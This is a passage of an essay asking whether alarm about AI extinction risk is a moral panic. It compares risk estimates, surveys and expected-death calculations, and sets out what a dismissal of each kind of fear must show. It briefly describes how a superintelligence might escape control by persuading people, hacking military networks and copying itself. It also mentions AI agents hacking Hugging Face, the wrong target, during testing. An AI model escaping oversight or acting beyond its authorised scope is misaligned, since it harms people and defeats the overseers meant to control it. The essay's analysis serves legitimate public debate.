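Even if all three premises were true, people might not have exaggerated the danger. An alarm could resemble a panic, enrich the people who raise it, crowd out other worries and still be accurate. Harper thinks several past alarms were partly accurate. In the 1924 essay, Churchill wondered whether someone might discover a bomb the size of an orange with the force of a thousand tons of explosive. The Hiroshima bomb, 21 years later, was much bigger than an orange and had the force of about 15,000 tons.

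Harper draws some comfort from the fact that nearly every generation has expected to be the last and humanity has survived. Survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because only a species that had survived could look back on those predictions. Some of the predictions may also have helped prevent the disasters they described. Less than a year after Churchill's essay, governments signed the Geneva Protocol against chemical and biological weapons, and Harper points out that armies did not use chemical weapons on the battlefields of Europe in the Second World War. His argument is stronger for automation, because people wrongly predicted in the 1920s, the 1960s and the 1980s that machines would soon make human workers unnecessary.

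The argument works better against people who believe in the danger only because important people do. A woman who has never studied AI might think there is a 1 per cent chance that it will cause a catastrophe, then raise her estimate to 10 per cent when she reads that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have signed a statement about extinction. Suppose she then reads Luccioni and LaCroix, and decides that the three men would have signed whether or not the danger was real, because signing made their products sound impressive. Their signatures would no longer be evidence of danger to her, so she should go back to 1 per cent.

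She has no reason to go below 1 per cent, because learning that a witness is unreliable doesn't show that his testimony is false. She may not have to go all the way back to 1 per cent, either. Hinton signed the same statement after giving up his job at Google, and Bengio is a university professor. If she thinks these two would not have signed for publicity, she should keep some of the increase.

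## What a dismissal must show for each kind of threat

A critic who calls a fear a moral panic usually claims, in Garland's words, both that "no one here is getting hurt" and that "no one here is doing wrong". Only the first claim is relevant to a fear of physical harm.

Suppose teenagers have started swimming naked in a town's reservoir. Some residents object to the nakedness, and a critic can tell them that bodies are nothing to be ashamed of. Other residents are afraid that somebody will drown, and to answer them the critic has to show that the reservoir is safe, for instance because it is only three feet deep.

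Some criminologists of the late 1970s mixed up the two claims. Garland recalls that they used "moral panic" to dismiss reports of rising crime. Recorded crime kept rising, and conservatives mocked the criminologists as out of touch. Their attitude suited an argument about long hair, but it could not settle how often people were robbed.

A critic of AI fears also needs to distinguish being unpersuaded from thinking the fears are exaggerated. Someone who finds the case for AI catastrophe unproven, as Lawfare's reviewer did, may still think it has a one in a hundred chance of being right. To call the fear a panic, the critic needs evidence that the danger is much smaller than frightened people think.

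### Judging whether a fear is out of proportion

Calling a fear a panic does not show that it is exaggerated, so a critic needs evidence that would be just as strong if nobody were alarmed. Goode and Ben-Yehuda suggest checking whether campaigners have invented or inflated their figures, and whether people neglect other conditions that do as much harm. Human extinction has no casualty figures to check, but critics can still compare it with other dangers if someone estimates its probability.

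Jock Young told Garland that analysts of moral panics treat a reaction as proportionate to people's underlying anxieties, not to the conduct they condemn. Those anxieties may explain the reaction, but they don't show how serious the danger is. If a woman checks her cooker ten times a night because her mother died in a gas explosion, an engineer would still need to look for a leak to find out whether the cooker is safe.

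Physicists gave a model answer to a fear of extinction in 2008. Before the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, started up, some people feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The physicists replied that cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth, the Sun and much denser stars at higher energies than the collider's for billions of years without destroying them. Their reply would have been equally good whatever the character or motives of the people who were worried.

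Nobody has an equally good reply to concerns about superintelligent AI, because nothing comparable has already happened in nature. Someone who dismisses those concerns has to argue from what AI systems can do, what they tend to do and what would stop them, so a confident answer is harder to reach.

### An illustrative sum

Some invented numbers give a rough idea of how small the danger would have to be before people could ignore it.

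Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone within ten years. With eight billion people alive, that comes to 8 million expected deaths, or 800,000 a year. Road accidents kill roughly 1.2 million people a year. So somebody who is 99.9 per cent sure that AI won't kill everyone in the next decade should still think of the danger as being on something like the scale of road deaths. (The two totals are equal at a probability of 0.15 per cent.)

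If the chance is one in a million, the expected number of deaths falls to 8,000, or 800 a year, which is about how many people die on the roads every six hours. Two people can therefore agree that extinction is extremely unlikely and still differ by a factor of a thousand about how much it matters.

Getting a risk estimate down from 0.1 per cent to one in a million is harder than it looks. Imagine a sceptic who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that anyone will build an AI far more capable than people within ten years. If someone does, he sees a 10 per cent chance that it will try to get rid of us, and if it tries, a 3 per cent chance that it will kill everyone. Although he doubts every step, his estimate is still 0.09 per cent. To reach one in a million, he would have to lower each step to, say, 1 per cent. His estimate also leaves out other routes to extinction, such as a person using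 AI to make a pathogen.

The sum doesn't settle how a government should spend its money. Officials know that seat belts and speed cameras save lives, while an AI safety rule that doesn't work would save nobody, however great the danger. The sum also equates a small chance of losing everyone with the certain loss of 8 million people, and Beck would have objected to that.

### Beck's objection and its limits

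Like opponents of nuclear power, Beck argues in *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution* that no probability of annihilation is small enough to accept. He objects that calculations of accident risk hide the difference between an aircraft crash and the explosion of a nuclear plant. He also argues that even an accident cannot strictly refute a forecast of safety. If engineers predict one meltdown in 10,000 years and it happens the following week, they can say it was the one they predicted.

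Beck is right that expected deaths leave something out. After a disaster that killed 8 million people, the survivors could rebuild, and there would be later generations. Anyone who cares about those generations will think that counting expected deaths understates how bad extinction would be.

But if every probability of annihilation is too large, the rule forbids almost everything. Building AI carries some chance of annihilation, and so does refusing to build it, since AI might have helped to stop an engineered plague. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote a dialogue about a similar difficulty, in which a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring him a huge reward the next day. Pascal is almost sure the man is lying, but the mugger keeps raising the reward until it outweighs the doubt, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

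The calculation of expected deaths isn't open to this trick as long as it counts only the eight billion people now alive, because nobody can raise that number with more frightening rhetoric. At a probability of one in a trillion, it gives less than one death in a thousand years, and people can reasonably ignore the threat. The problem returns if somebody also counts trillions of possible descendants, because then a minute probability can outweigh everything else.

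Beck himself writes that a system with no chance of an accident would require perfect control, "some kind of dictatorship in everyday life". If a government inspected every computer on Earth to make sure nobody was training a dangerous AI, it might prevent a catastrophe, but its citizens would have good reason to fear for their political standing.

A claim that a probability is very small also needs a lot of support. In a 2010 paper about the Large Hadron Collider, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued that when an expert calculates a tiny risk, the chance that the calculation is wrong may be much bigger than the risk. Suppose a critic is 99.9 per cent sure that her argument that AI could not kill everyone is sound, but would put the danger at 10 per cent if it were unsound. Her overall estimate should then be at least 0.01 per cent, which is a hundred times one in a million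 and works out at 80,000 expected deaths a year.

### What researchers and forecasters estimate

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). If he is right, the expected toll is at least 800 million deaths, or 80 million a year. That is more than the number of people who now die annually of all causes, so the average person would be more likely to be killed by AI in the next ten years than by everything else combined.

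The Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* points out that Hubinger was speaking for himself and not for Anthropic. He later said that the risk from current models was low. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10 per cent was "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", as International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports. If nobody knows how to estimate the danger, there is as much reason to distrust a critic who is certain that it is practically zero as there is to distrust the 10 per cent.

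The most often quoted survey, the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, asked for the probability that future advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of their answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent, according to Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

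These figures are less useful for the calculation than they look. The question has no deadline, so nobody can convert the answers into deaths per year. It also combines extinction with disempowerment, which are different losses and call for different replies. A researcher who answered 20 per cent may have been thinking mostly of a world like the one with the dam and the polite letter, where nobody dies.

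Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI researchers, was one of about 20,000 people invited to take the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he declined because he thought many of the questions assumed the doomers' point of view. 2,778 researchers took part. If many others refused for Dietterich's reason, the published risk estimates are too high. The wording of the questions also affected the answers, though not enormously. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

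*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to a similar question from the audience at a Harvard event about AI risk. The median answer was already in the 40 to 60 per cent range before the event began. People who go to such events are probably more worried than most, which suggests how much the answers depend on who is asked.

Kauk also put the researchers' question to 241 AI language models. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of their answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a far narrower range than the researchers'. These answers aren't independent evidence. Surveys, experts or similar sources were mentioned in 18 per cent of the models' explanations, and Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating an average of what people have written. Someone who gets "about 10 per cent" from three chatbots has therefore learned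 very little, and may wrongly believe that there is real agreement on the figure.

Named individuals disagree even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from the computer scientists Yann LeCun (below 0.01 per cent), Yoshua Bengio (20 per cent) and Roman Yampolskiy (99.9 per cent). Some of the estimates cover only extinction, while others include permanent disempowerment. LeCun's figure is an upper limit, so his estimate could be much lower. If it were exactly 0.01 per cent over ten years, that would still mean 80,000 expected deaths a year.

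Between May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a more precise question. A panel that included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progress was slow and 10 per cent if it was rapid. In the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

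At today's population, a catastrophe of that size would kill at least 800 million people. A 10 per cent chance of it by 2100 means at least 80 million expected deaths, or about 1.1 million a year, close to the number of road deaths. A 2 per cent chance means about 200,000 a year. The forecasts are much lower than Hubinger's, with the median expert giving only a 1 per cent chance of such a catastrophe by 2030 even with rapid progress. They are still far too high for people to forget about the danger.

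The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, in which AI killed at least 50 people or caused $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert thought this 62 per cent likely and the median superforecaster 70 per cent, while members of the public said 35 per cent. In a panic, one would expect the public to be more frightened than the people who had studied the matter. AI experts may have reasons to think their own subject important, but the superforecasters have less of a stake in it and gave the highest figure.

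Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. A researcher could support that policy while thinking catastrophe only 1 per cent likely.

These numbers don't prove that the danger is real, and the International AI Safety Report 2026 found experts divided. But a critic who puts the chance at one in a million implies that the median researcher's estimate in the 2023 survey was 50,000 times too high. Even after allowing for the missing deadline and the refusals, she needs to explain how so many people who build these systems were so wrong. She may have a good explanation, since whole professions have been wrong before.

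### Arguments that address the danger

Critics who have tried to give an explanation make very different kinds of argument. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* sets out three that are common in the press, including the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. One of its seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI development, so the paper's reasoning is worth checking carefully.

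One argument is that AI can endanger humanity only through human failings, such as carelessness, greed or malice. Everyone already has reasons to reduce these failings, so nobody needs to spend much on studying an AI takeover. The paper objects that if every mistake by a programmer or a regulator counts as a human failing, the argument applies to any technology, from ladders to nuclear weapons, and we learn nothing about AI from it. If someone making the argument names a particular mistake, such as giving an AI system too much access to a company's network, then somebody has to study what the system might do with that access. Even if the argument succeeded, it would only help settle who should work on the problem and would not show that the danger is smaller.

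The other argument does bear on the size of the danger. It holds that people would have several chances to stop a hostile AI. Steven Pinker, the psychologist, advised anyone worried about a malevolent, all-powerful computer not to build one. A group of AI researchers argued that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity and chips, much as we depend on plants for oxygen, so it would want to keep us alive. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether humans wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. (By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk himself, though he had misuse by people in mind.)

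The paper answers that a superintelligence could make money on the financial markets, persuade people to help it, break into military networks and leave copies of itself in many places. It concludes that people have a good chance of stopping such a system only before building it, and that this would require them to recognise the danger and cooperate. Its authors were pessimistic about cooperation because no leading AI company had joined the 2023 pause.

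The events of 2026 give the critics some support, because they show that people do sometimes intervene. Anthropic voluntarily held back a model called Mythos, and in June the United States government suspended foreigners' access to two of the company's models. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel saw a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. But Anthropic had already built its models when these interventions happened, and the paper argues that by then it may be too late.

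The paper's answer also has a weakness, because it defines a superintelligence as something that far exceeds people in almost every field and then assumes it has whatever ability the story needs. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, raises a practical difficulty in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. He compares making a virus to building with Lego without instructions, where the order, temperature and surroundings all have to be right and one misplaced piece ruins the model. He says drug design would be easy if cleverness were enough.

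Thomas Larsen, a researcher who takes the danger seriously, replies that scientists already ask AI systems which experiments to run, so a much cleverer system could trick somebody into doing the laboratory work. Xing and Larsen disagree about how far good advice can replace skill and equipment. Scientists could test this by giving beginners AI help with harmless laboratory procedures and counting how many succeed.

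Xing's argument is about the danger itself and doesn't depend on anybody's motives or tone of voice. If Xing is right about viruses, the sceptic in the illustrative sum can lower his last figure, the 3 per cent chance that a hostile system would succeed in killing everyone, but he would still have to consider other ways such a system might do it.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute demands in the same article that people who predict catastrophe make claims that others can prove or disprove. Nobody would be left to check a prediction of extinction, but forecasters can make testable claims about the steps leading to it, such as the laboratory work that Xing describes.

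### False alarms about physical harm

A fear of physical harm can be entirely false, as the fear of satanic abuse was. If extinction would be a physical loss, we know what sort of evidence to ask for, but that evidence may contradict the fear.

Calculating expected deaths can make a weak claim look stronger than it is. Anybody can guess that there is a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone, multiply it by eight billion people and get 800 million expected deaths, but that figure is no more reliable than the guess.

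False alarms about physical danger can also cause physical harm. Researchers linked the 1976 American swine flu vaccine, given to prevent an epidemic that never came, to several hundred cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, an illness that can cause paralysis. If governments stopped AI research because of a danger that did not exist, they might lose medicines that would have saved many people. Critics of AI fears who worry about such harms have a serious reason to speak up, but they still need evidence that the danger is small.

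### Panic, tact and denial

Garland thinks that the label "moral panic" raises an ethical question as well as a factual one. Anyone who applies it suggests that the people it describes are mistaken, hysterical and driven by some hidden conflict. Garland calls this "the analyst's revenge", because sociologists are putting a negative label on people who do the same to others.

Six months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, a journalist asked three experts on moral panics, Joel Best, Philip Jenkins and Eric Goode, whether the American reaction was one. All three refused to call it a moral panic, although they noted that it fitted the model in most respects. Garland suspects they refused mainly because so many people were grieving.

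Their tact was understandable, but later writers who did call the reaction a panic described its consequences for people caught up in the repression that followed, and those people might have welcomed a sociologist's opinion in 2002. The three experts could have said that the response was excessive in some respects without suggesting that anyone was hysterical. Critics of AI fears have the same option. A critic who tells Hubinger that his figure is a hundred times too high, and explains why, gives him a claim he can answer, whereas telling him that he is panicking shifts the conversation to his state of mind, which he probably knows better than the critic does.

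The cases also differ in timing. After 2001, sociologists could wait a few years, until people were calmer and the danger was easier to judge. Nobody could reconsider after human extinction. But a critic who waits to be sure that AI is harmless may wait forever, and allow many bad laws in the meantime.

Cohen distinguished three forms of denial, the opposite error to panic. In literal denial, people say nothing happened. In interpretive denial, they admit something happened but say it wasn't what it seemed. In implicatory denial, they accept the facts but say what happened wasn't really bad.

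The break-in at Hugging Face shows how Cohen's categories of denial might apply to AI, and why the word "denial" needs as much care as "panic" does. Nobody seriously claims that the break-in didn't occur. Some people say that the agents were only doing the hacking their testers had asked for, against the wrong target, and others say that nobody got hurt. Cohen's scheme would class the first remark as interpretive denial and the second as implicatory denial, but both are largely true. A remark is denial only if it hides something that matters, and anyone who calls it denial has to show what it hides.

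Cohen was also writing mainly about atrocities that had already happened, where investigators could find graves and witnesses. A person who doubts a future catastrophe has no such evidence to ignore. She may be wrong, even disastrously wrong, but calling her a denier implies that the evidence has already settled the question.

### Different threats, different burdens

A critic has the most freedom to dismiss a fear when it concerns only the moral order. If a man thinks it shameful that his neighbour has a chatbot girlfriend, the critic can reply that nobody is getting hurt and that it is none of his business. She should first check that the practice doesn't deceive or exploit anyone, because if it does, the objection is about more than the man's moral code. She also has to take a moral position of her own. Garland doubts that a sociologist can call a moral concern excessive without choosing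 sides, so a critic who claims only to describe the reaction is probably hiding an opinion about chatbots.

To dismiss people's fear of losing their political standing, a critic needs to show that they would still have a real say or could get it back. The fear has some basis even in the near future. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated a roughly 25 per cent chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progressed rapidly.

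A critic could also accept that people would lose their say and argue that they would be better off without it. That is a respectable moral argument, and she would have to make it to those people before they lost their say.

| Kind of threat | Example | Replies that don't answer it | What a dismissal must show | Useful evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moral order | Love between a person and a chatbot is shameful | "Most people don't mind"; "It's a new technology, you'll get used to it" | The practice wrongs nobody, and others need not share the code it offends | Whether anyone suffers deception or exploitation; after that, moral argument |
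| Political standing | Governments that no longer need people will stop listening to them | "Everyone will be rich"; "You can still vote" | People would keep a real say in decisions, or could recover it | Whether elections and protests still change policy; whether people can still reverse a transfer of power to AI |
| Physical harm | AI will kill everyone | "Be more broad-minded"; "The people saying this profit from it"; "It's unproven" | The chance of the harm is much smaller than frightened people think, and small enough to rank below dangers they accept | What AI systems can do and tend to do; whether safeguards hold; which steps towards the harm are unlikely, and why |
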